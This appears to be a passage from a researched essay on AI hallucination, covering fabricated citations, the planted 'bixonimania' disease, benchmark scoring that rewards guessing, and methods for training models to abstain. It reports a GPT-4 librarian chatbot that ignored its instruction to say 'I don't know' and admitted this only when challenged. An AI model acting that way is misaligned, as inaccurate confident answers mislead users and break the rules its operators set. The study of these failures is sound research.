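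### Invented categories in an Islamic library

A library catalogue can lend authority to an invention without citing a source. The Digital Maktaba project is building an AI-assisted catalogue for the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo, which has a large collection in Arabic script. In *The Illusion of Knowledge*, El Ganadi (2026) describes the errors the project's scholars have had to correct.

When told that the collection was multilingual, ChatGPT proposed the categories "Sīrah in Arabic", "Sīrah in Persian" and "Sīrah in Azerbaijani". *Sīrah* is the biography of Muhammad. El Ganadi explains that these categories have no basis in Islamic bibliography, which organises works by theme and doctrine, though a library could reasonably sort such books by language. A reader who saw "Sīrah in Azerbaijani" in a catalogue might take it for an established branch of learning, and other libraries might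 copy the heading.

In another test, a model had to label passages with subjects from a fixed list. It filed a passage that mentioned Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, three of the first four caliphs, under Christians living in Muslim lands. Another output was partly in Chinese and included a label that was not on the list.

The project also built a chatbot librarian on GPT-4 and told it to reply "I don't know" when it lacked the information. In 2024 it often speculated anyway, and it acknowledged breaking the rule only after a user pointed this out. El Ganadi presents these cases as types of error and does not calculate rates. She also lists fabricated hadiths but gives no count or worked example, so the IslamicEval figures are much better evidence about those.

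Her most recent examples are convincing images of old manuscript pages, with stained parchment and notes in the margins, that Gemini produced in March 2026. The opening formula, "In the name of God", was correct or nearly correct, but most of the rest was meaningless imitation script. Someone who can't read Arabic could easily mistake such an image for an attested source.

### How an invention acquires sources

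An invented claim can pick up real sources after the event:

1. A model invents a reference or a fact.
2. Somebody publishes it in an article or on a web page.
3. A search engine or scholarly index lists it.
4. Another person or model finds the listing and repeats the claim, which now has a source.

After a few rounds, the claim may seem to have several sources, but they all go back to the first output, much as the stories about Ostara's hare go back to Oberle. People created circular sources long before chatbots did. *GhostCite* (2026) cites earlier research showing that scholars sometimes listed works that did not exist and often copied references without reading the originals.

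The second step is now common in science. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references also fail to match a database, so they measured how far failures had risen above their level before ChatGPT. They estimated that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented citations in 2025. By August of that year, the rate was 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities, and 0.39% on arXiv, which mostly covers physics, mathematics and computing. When they followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the journal versions.

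CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that an audit in *The Lancet* found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many, about 8,140, for a single month in the same biomedical archive. The main reason for the gap is probably that the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and many invented references have neither. The audit found a similar trend, though, with affected papers rising from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Neither audit proves that AI wrote any particular reference, as Badalova and Mayr point out, because fraud and human carelessness also produce fabricated references.

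In PRIO's *Authorship and Involuntary Attribution*, Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, a legal sociologist in Oslo, describes finding an unfamiliar article under her own name in the bibliography of a book chapter. The title sounded so much like her work that she searched her old emails for it. The journal confirmed that it had never published anything by her. By then Google Scholar listed the article as cited once. The chapter's author said they didn't know where the reference came from, so AI is the likely but unproven explanation. Sandvik notes that correcting the book would not remove the Google Scholar listing.

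Zhao and colleagues report that such listings are multiplying, and their own method is vulnerable to them. They accepted a doubtful reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but an invented paper would pass if enough people had cited it.

### Bixonimania

The best-documented case of the fourth step is "bixonimania", an eye condition supposedly caused by screens. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to see whether language models would repeat it. In early 2024 her team posted two blog entries and two preprints about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes obvious signs that it was a joke: the lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues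 on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the papers stated that it was entirely made up.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some users got these answers when they asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the disease. Several scientists then cited the preprints in papers, evidently without reading them. Anyone who looked up the disease by then would have found apparently independent support for it from chatbots and researchers.

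The experiment shows how false information gets from a web page into models' answers and the scientific literature. It doesn't show models confabulating, because people invented the disease and planted the false information, and the chatbots repeated it. The chatbots were also models from early 2024.

None of these studies follows a model's invention about history, folklore or religion through all four steps, though such a case may exist untraced. The closest historical example is in Kansa (2026), *Archaeology in the AI Era*. Kansa looked up the age of the Great Sphinx, and AI summaries from Bing and Google presented two very different dates as though the question were open. Egyptologists generally date the Sphinx to about 2500 BCE. The much older dates are a fringe claim that came from human writers, and the models gave it more standing than it has among specialists.

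The closest parallel in religion is older than chatbots. In 2005 an anonymous user added an invented Aboriginal Australian god called Jar'Edo Wens to Wikipedia. The name may be "Jared Owens" with different spacing. Wikipedia's editors did not delete the page until 2015, and by then a philosopher had listed Jar'Edo Wens as a god in a published book.

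## Why models state invented traditions with confidence

The chatbots that cited imaginary papers could have said they knew of none. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why models guess instead. Pretraining leaves models prone to some errors on rare facts, and most of the tests that developers then use reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

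Their main example is birthdays, because no rule connects a person with a date. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates. All were wrong, although the researchers had asked it to answer only if it knew. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many texts mention it, but an ordinary person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all.

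The researchers use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model has never seen. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. It can only guess at these, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. So a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts that appear once indicate how many others the model has never seen, though they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

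A base model guesses because it imitates its training text, and people who write obituaries usually give a date of birth. If they more often wrote that the date was unknown, the minimum error rate would be lower, because the theorem counts only facts that the text states. In full, it holds with at least 99% probability that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the text, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the real text that are made up of answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. Pretraining tends to keep this difference small, because training can reduce the penalty by adjusting those probabilities until the two shares match.

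A more general result covers facts that follow some pattern. Suppose a program sorts a list of statements, half of them true and half plausible errors, by whether the model gives each one a high probability. The model's error rate when it generates statements is at least roughly twice the program's error rate. If the program does no better than chance, it is wrong half the time, and nearly everything the model states on the subject will be false. Hymns to Eostre would be such a subject, since nothing in the training text distinguishes the real words from plausible alternatives.

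This suggests that models will do badly on thin records, where most facts appear once or never. But the theorem can't give an error rate for any one tradition, because the term containing N is very large for small collections, and the writing about a village rite contains fewer than a million statements. With 10,000 training examples, the term exceeds 90 percentage points, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. If 20% of the facts appear once and calibration is perfect, the minimum is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million.

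The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that each answer is independent of the others. Real text contains many errors, which should make models worse. Customs, unlike birthdays, follow patterns, so a model can sometimes guess them correctly. It can also wrongly apply a pattern to an exception, as the models did when they approved a marriage that followed the general rules of caste but broke a local one.

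Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's four authors, called the work "entirely theoretical" in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Researchers have since done some testing. In 2025, Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns trained small models on artificial data and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. The models hallucinated more when that share was higher, as the theory predicts.

### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

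These errors are inevitable only in base models. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Their second claim is about why chatbots still invent answers after post-training.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

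p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

When a test gives zero points for both abstaining and wrong answers, guessing raises a model's expected score even if the guess is unlikely to be right. A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. A vague answer such as "sometime in autumn" scores zero, so the model does better to guess a specific date such as "September 30". For the same reason, a model that can't place a quotation does better to name a chapter and verse than to admit it doesn't know the source.

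Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such tests, a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that says it doesn't know. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better whenever the search finds nothing useful.

The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that test scores are the main reason chatbots guess. Developers can reward abstention in training regardless of how public tests are scored. The people who rate a model's answers may also prefer confident ones. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, who found that the preference data used in post-training was biased against hedged text.

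Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in 2025 that if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, users would soon leave for a more confident rival. This is mainly a commercial objection to the remedy, but it also suggests another cause. If Xing is right, companies would have a reason to build confident chatbots even if every test penalised wrong answers.

### How often current models guess

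Models from companies that compete on the same tests differ enormously in how much they guess. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and the humanities. Models must answer from memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

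The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the rest.

The table combines results from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) with one result from the test's own page. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

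| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

The most knowledgeable model in the test, Claude Fable 5.2, is less cautious than Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable leads with 79% of answers correct and a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12% of all the questions wrong, which is roughly 57% of those it didn't answer correctly (its hallucination rate). Gemini, at high effort, got only 58% right but about 5% wrong.

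For a thinly recorded tradition, the hallucination rate is the more relevant figure, because the model will lack most of the answers. At the same rates, on a hundred questions that a model couldn't answer, Gemini 4 Argon would give about 4 wrong answers and GPT-6.2 Astra about 59. The rates may not carry over, because AA-Omniscience doesn't test folk religion and its questions have known answers. For the Uppsala chants, the right reply is that nobody knows the words.

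Models also guessed often in 2025. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that November, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and Grok 4 a rate of 64%, although both got 39% of the questions right. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that became too easy, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the newer ones.

The spread from 4% to 59% suggests that right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing but doesn't make it inevitable. Grading is also beginning to change. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's overall index now rewards a low hallucination rate, at half the weight of accuracy.

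### Perplexity and the Classical Chinese experiment

A model that guesses may still have some internal sign that the subject is unfamiliar. Researchers often look for one by measuring perplexity, which indicates how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

The formula averages the pretraining penalty, −ln p, over every token and then undoes the logarithm. If a model gave the three tokens of a phrase probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, as though the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

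Chen and colleagues used perplexity to test whether a model could tell real history from invented. They trained a small model from scratch on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese, China's literary language from antiquity until the early twentieth century. The texts included dynastic histories, Buddhist sutras, Daoist works and more than 300,000 poems. The model had no post-training, so nobody had taught it to admit ignorance. They then measured its perplexity on three groups of 92 historical prompts.

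| Group | Example | Average perplexity | Compared with real events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | The general Huo Qubing marches from Longxi in 121 BCE | 31.3 | 1 |
| Invented events | Emperor Taizong orders the general Li Jing to conquer the Arab empire | 74.7 | 2.39 times |
| Real people with invented deeds | The poet Su Shi passes the examination of 1057 and presents the art of flying | 132.8 | 4.24 times |

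The model's scores therefore did differ, on average. Chen and colleagues attribute the highest scores to the mismatch between a known person and an unexpected deed. That may be right, but their published examples in this group include flying and a mirror that shows distant things, so the strangeness of the deeds could also have raised the scores.

The model's writing showed none of this uncertainty. In one prompt, the admiral Zheng He brought the art of flying home from the far west. The model continued the story, writing that the emperor had it tested in the palace gardens, rewarded Zheng He and ordered ten flying boats to patrol the sea.

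The researchers also counted expressions of ignorance, such as "I do not know" and "I have not heard". These appeared in 8.3% of responses to familiar questions but only 3.5% of responses to unfamiliar ones. Classical authors often had officials politely say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model seems to have learned to use the formula on the subjects where it had seen it.

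The evidence for this reversal is weak. The two averages come from seven snapshots of a single training run, which are not independent, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The safer conclusion is that the model expressed ignorance no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. It also didn't express ignorance more often as training went on, even though the gap in perplexity between real and invented events grew.

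The same team tested four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones, with 30 prompts in each group. In every English model, invented events had higher perplexity than real ones, and the ratio rose from 1.70 in the smallest model to 2.51 in the largest. Of the Japanese models, only the largest showed the effect. None of the seven expressed significantly more uncertainty on unfamiliar questions. For example, the largest GPT-2 completed a sentence about the population of Mars with a figure of 6.6 billion people.

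All eight models were tiny by current standards, with at most 1.56 billion parameters, and none had the post-training that chatbots receive. Counting set phrases is a crude way to measure doubt, and the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. The experiment shows that learning to predict text didn't teach these models to admit ignorance, but it is weak evidence about current chatbots, many of which do admit it. Even a small model can do so, since LFM3-1.7B, which is only slightly larger than the largest GPT-2, has a hallucination rate of just 8% on AA-Omniscience.

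Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on prompts written by people. But a stanza composed by a model consists mostly of tokens the model rates as likely, so it will usually have low perplexity even if it is entirely invented. Perplexity may therefore work better for detecting false premises in users' questions than false answers.

### Familiar names and unknown facts

Researchers can also look for signs of ignorance inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into distinct features. Some of these features indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. Manipulating them in a chat model changed how often it refused to answer.

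They had trained the tool on the base model, before any chat training. This suggests that the model learned to recognise names during pretraining, and that post-training then connected this ability to refusals. If so, it would help explain why the Classical Chinese model had an internal signal that never appeared in its output.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced this problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Features for declining to answer were active by default when a user asked a question, but other features suppressed them when the model recognised a name. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write, but it said it couldn't confidently name one by a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name was apparently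 familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers.

ChatGPT's invented book by Harold Coward fits this pattern, though nobody traced what happened inside that model. Questions about traditions also often combine a famous name with a detail that no source records. If asked what the druids chanted at a funeral, for example, a model may recognise the druids and invent the chant. It might be more cautious about the priests of a people it had never encountered, even if an ethnographer had written down their chants.

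### Familiarity and attestation

Perplexity and name recognition both reflect familiarity, or how well something fits the text a model learned from. A historian asks whether a claim is attested, which depends on its sources. Familiarity and attestation often coincide, because people write a lot about well-documented events, but a claim can have either one without the other.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
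|---|---|---|
| **Attested** | The first verse of Genesis | A marriage rule in one village in Uttar Pradesh |
| **Unattested** | Eostre's hare as an ancient myth | The god Jar'Edo Wens on the day he appeared on Wikipedia |

The hare and the marriage rule are the dangerous cases. A model is more confident in a story that thousands of websites have copied from one another than in a genuine custom that one scholar recorded. A historian would count those websites as a single source, but pretraining does not. Each copy that stays in the training text makes the model more likely to predict the same words.

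Theories of hallucination can also overlook falsehoods in the training text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything that belongs to the kind of documents the model learns from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it states something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, so Jar'Edo Wens would have counted as a fact for ten years. The 2025 paper separates true statements from false ones, but its theorems assume that the training text contains only true ones. It mentions repeated falsehoods under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but doesn't analyze them formally. Its minimum error rate therefore doesn't cover invented traditions that people have already spread.

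Some of Chen and colleagues' prompts about invented events had lower perplexity than prompts about real ones. A prompt about Li Jing's real campaign against the Turks had a perplexity of 27.1, compared with 21.7 for an invented star that fell on the Song capital and turned into a giant, and 24.7 for an invented heavenly being who taught an emperor the arts of immortality. Chinese histories contain many portents, which is presumably why these inventions were more predictable to the model than the real campaign. In the largest GPT-2, a sentence that made Napoleon the first person to send an email scored 7.9, below the average of 10.2 for real events.

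The researchers chose these few examples for publication, and the averages still favoured real events. But the examples show that no single cut-off could separate true prompts from false ones. The Classical Chinese model averaged 229 on a broad set of ordinary classical prompts, about three times its average for invented history.

There is better evidence that models repeat familiar falsehoods. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a popular misconception. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, probably because those models had learned the misconceptions better. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training has since reduced these errors.

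TruthfulQA covers only half of the problem, because it doesn't test whether models doubt things that are true but obscure. A direct test would need both widely repeated inventions and genuine customs with a single good source. Researchers would match them for length, style and strangeness, then compare the models' internal signals and answers. No published study seems to have done this for religion or folklore.

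A model can still give the right answer about a familiar invented tradition if the correction is also well known. For example, the hare's real history is on the Library of Congress website, so a model may have learned it. The risk of error is greater when nobody has published an investigation of a claim, because the model may have learned the claim from dozens of pages without being trained on any account of where it came from.

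## Training and equipping models to signal uncertainty

If a test gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a model can raise its score by guessing. Taking points off for wrong answers reduces that incentive. Developers can also train a model to abstain, give it a collection of texts to search, or have it withhold an answer when several attempts disagree. These methods have reduced false answers in tests, but the tests mostly used questions with known answers, and questions about traditions often have no known answer.

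### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If t stands for that threshold, then:

L = t / (1 − t)

To get the best score, a model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain and score 0. At 80%, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

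| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 9 | −3 |

Penalties for wrong answers are much older than chatbots, and the American SAT once used them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the group's 2025 paper, proposes stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and otherwise abstain.

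They tried this on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a check in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed.

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated: without → with check | Score, penalty of 1 stated: without → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
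| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers, but it also threw out some right ones. A company would therefore adopt it if it scored its models with the stated penalty, but not if it judged them by accuracy alone. Stating the penalty also helped by itself. GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did, with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer in both cases.

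The models still guessed far too often when mistakes were heavily penalized. Kalai and colleagues found that with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that always replied "I don't know" would have done.

People who ask about a ritual rarely state a confidence threshold, as the researchers acknowledge. The developer of a religious app could set one, but the right figure depends on the use. A verse for a sermon should have a higher threshold than one for a pub quiz.

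The answer key is a bigger problem for questions about traditions. If the key comes from popular websites, a model could lose points for denying that the hare was Ostara's ancient companion. And if a question asks for the words of the Uppsala chants, the correct reply is that no source records them. A model can give that reply with high confidence, but a marking scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "don't know" may count it as abstention and give it no credit.

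### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Models can already use their confidence to decide when to abstain, though not very well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, usually answered unless its confidence fell below about 39%. By the formula above, that makes sense only if a wrong answer loses about 0.63 of a point. When the researchers specified a threshold, the model gave too little weight to its own confidence.

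The earliest training methods, which *TIAR* (2026) reviews, fine-tuned models on examples in which "I don't know" was the desired answer. This requires first finding out which questions the model gets wrong. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) avoids this step by using the probabilities the model gives the tokens in its answers. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher average probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 73% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" where the average probability was low and to keep its own answer where it was high. They report that this was competitive with training on answers marked right or wrong.

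This method takes few resources, but it could backfire when applied to claims about traditions, because a model's confidence partly reflects how often it has seen a claim. It could teach a model to keep repeating the story of Ostara's hare and to say "I'm not sure" about a real marriage rule that one ethnographer recorded.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a model by scoring its replies, commonly with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) describes how this scheme can lead a model to abstain on everything. Early in training, the model's replies to a hard question may all be either wrong or abstentions, so the abstentions score best. Once the model only abstains, all its replies get the same score, and learning stops because there is no difference in score to learn from.

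*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which studies models that search for information, adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. If an earlier version of the model answered a question correctly 20% of the time, abstaining earns 0.8; if it was correct 90% of the time, abstaining earns 0.1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The reward for abstaining also falls if the model abstains too often overall and rises if it abstains too rarely.

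A fixed scheme builds in one confidence threshold. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow whatever threshold the user states. An earlier attempt had failed because the model behaved the same way at every threshold. They traced this to a step in the usual training method. The program generates a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

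Suppose two replies are wrong and two are abstentions, which earn 0. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, the wrong replies get −1 and the abstentions get +1. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the results are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation has removed the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one.

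He and colleagues left out the division. The penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. Scaling all the rewards at one threshold by the same factor doesn't change when answering is worthwhile.

A small model with 4 billion parameters was tested on eight sets of questions. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested.

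The gain nearly disappeared on obscure facts. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, a larger version with 30 billion parameters got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. The published figures imply that when it could abstain, it was still right on only about 9% of the questions it answered, so it had not learned which obscure facts it knew. It did abstain more than a model with ordinary training, which raised its average score from −0.309 to −0.132, but abstaining every time would have scored 0.

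The researchers explain that errors on such tests often come from missing knowledge, which leaves a model little basis for choosing an answer. A model would have the same problem with questions about a village rite described in one article. A larger model might know more of these facts, but Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions have no available answer, however large the model is.

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, which lets users decide how much confidence is enough. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result. Lower scores are better, and a wrong answer scores 0.81 if the model was 90% confident but 0.36 if it was 60% confident. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than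 random guessing with suitably low confidence would have. Two models beat the human tester, so good calibration is possible, at least on questions that list the right answer among the options.

Elmahjub and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 rarely abstained from answering questions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained slightly more than the others they tested, but still only 3.66% of the time, which the researchers judged far too low given how much it didn't know.

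### Retrieval and exact lookup

A model that can look up a text doesn't have to judge how well it remembers the text. Kalai and colleagues point out that a book or article is usually mentioned in many places, so their theory about facts that appear only once doesn't explain why models invent so many references. They suggest that a neural network may be a less reliable store of titles than a database.

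Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues tested how much searching the Quran helps models answer questions about Islam (*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*, 2026). Their benchmark, IslamicFaithQA, has 3,810 questions in Arabic and English, each with one short correct answer. They stored the Quran as 6,236 separate verses. In ordinary retrieval, a program finds the five verses closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model. In agentic retrieval, the model runs searches itself and can open particular verses before it answers.

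| Model | Alone | After training on Islamic material | With ordinary retrieval | With agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 30.8% | 38.9% | 48.9% |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.7% | No extra training | 51.5% | 57.3% |

One question was when the time for Fajr, the dawn prayer, begins. With ordinary retrieval, Qwen answered "dawn" but equated this with sunrise, when the time for the prayer ends. With agentic retrieval, it correctly answered "true dawn" and cited Quran 2:187.

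Even the best system failed to give the right answer 43% of the time. Bhatia and colleagues report abstention rates only for models without retrieval, so readers can't tell how many of these failures were false answers rather than abstentions. The search covered only the Quran, but about a quarter of the questions concerned inheritance law, which also draws on hadith and jurists' reasoning. The researchers left out questions on which schools of law disagree. They also warn of "citation laundering", a term that fits an answer citing a real verse for a claim the verse doesn't support.

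Lookup works better when the user wants the exact words. *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content* (Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small open models reproduced fewer than 1% of the requested verses exactly, while the best commercial model reproduced 69%. When the researchers let small models fetch verses from a database with SQL, a standard query language, accuracy rose above 95%, though they call this result preliminary. The remaining errors could come from a model requesting the wrong verse or changing a word while copying. Software can prevent copying errors by inserting the stored text directly, as the YouVersion app does.

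Lookup can also settle whether a verse exists in a closed canon such as the Quran, because the database holds the whole text. There is no complete list of folk customs, so failing to find a custom is only weak evidence that it never existed, and weaker still if the search was poor. If a search for a midsummer bread ritual in one Welsh valley finds nothing, there may have been no such ritual. But perhaps nobody wrote it down, or the only description is in an undigitised notebook or uses a dialect word that the search didn't include.

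Software that checks references has a similar problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a tool that couldn't verify 12% to 14% of the entries in a test set. When it had to give a verdict on every entry, it caught 82% of the false references. When it could leave the unverifiable entries undecided, it caught 99.2% of the false references among the rest, with almost the same false-alarm rate. A search tool for folklore also needs a separate "not found" result, so that a model doesn't treat a failed search as proof that a custom never existed.

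A search can mislead a model even when it finds a real source. The Michigan newspaper that called the story of Ostara's hare one of the oldest in mythology shows that people were telling the story by 1900, but a model that treats any matching passage as support could cite the newspaper as evidence that the myth is ancient.

### Abstaining when answers disagree

When a model invents a detail, it often invents a different one when asked again, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. A program can therefore compare several answers and abstain if they differ by more than a chosen threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) sets a maximum error rate, then looks for the threshold that meets it with the fewest abstentions.

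In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin applied this idea to quotations from IslamicEval, the competition on false verses and hadiths. The competition required programs to label every quotation, but their system compares seven outputs from different language models and abstains when too many disagree with the majority.

On the development data for one task, the system beat the leaderboard's reference score once it abstained on 14% of quotations. When it abstained on 44%, it labelled about 94% of the rest correctly. The organisers haven't published the labels for the final test, so Rushdi and colleagues could not compare their system directly with the competition's entries.

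They chose the threshold with a Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the number of errors in a sample to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Suppose a system accepts 100 quotations and all of them are correct. If its true error rate were 10%, a perfect run of 100 would be extremely unlikely. If it were 1%, a perfect run would happen about 37% of the time, so the sample can't rule that out. The 95% bound is the error rate e at which a perfect run has a 5% chance:

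(1 − e)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

Even with no errors in 100 accepted quotations, the system's true error rate could be as high as about 3%. One error would raise that upper bound to about 4.7%. To bring the bound below 1%, the system would need 299 accepted quotations without an error.

The calculation has to be stricter if researchers try many thresholds and keep the best, because one may look good by luck. A union bound allows for this by dividing the 5% among the thresholds. With ten thresholds, each gets 0.5%, and a perfect run of 100 then gives a bound of about 5.2%. Rushdi and colleagues made an adjustment of this kind.

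The bound applies only to quotations like those in the sample. Researchers could build a sample of well-documented customs, but they could infer little from it about the error rate for customs that hardly anyone has described.

Comparing answers should catch some kinds of invention much better than others. Seven models asked for the Uppsala chants would probably compose seven different stanzas, and the system would abstain. But if they had all learned the same story about Ostara's hare, they might agree, and the system would accept it. Their agreement would be no more independent than that of the Greek and Roman writers who relied on Posidonius. The system might also reject a genuine custom that only one model had learned about.

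### The cost of abstaining too often

Muslim jurists have a proverb that whoever says "I don't know" has amassed half of knowledge. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly et al., 2025) quotes it and tests whether models abstain on religious questions. The dataset has 120 questions about worship, marriage and other matters, each answered in Arabic and English according to the four main Sunni schools of law, for a total of 960 question-and-answer pairs. These are based mostly on a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law.

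The abstention test used a tenth of the questions, with an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model had the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". A stricter version added that the person asking would also go to prison if the model made a mistake.

| Model | Prompt | Language | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Basic | Arabic | 90% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Basic | English | 20% | 40% |
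| GPT-4o | Basic | English | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | Strict | Arabic | 38% | 30% |
| Fanar | Strict | Arabic | 84% | Lower than Gemini's |
| Fanar | Strict | English | 4% | 54% |

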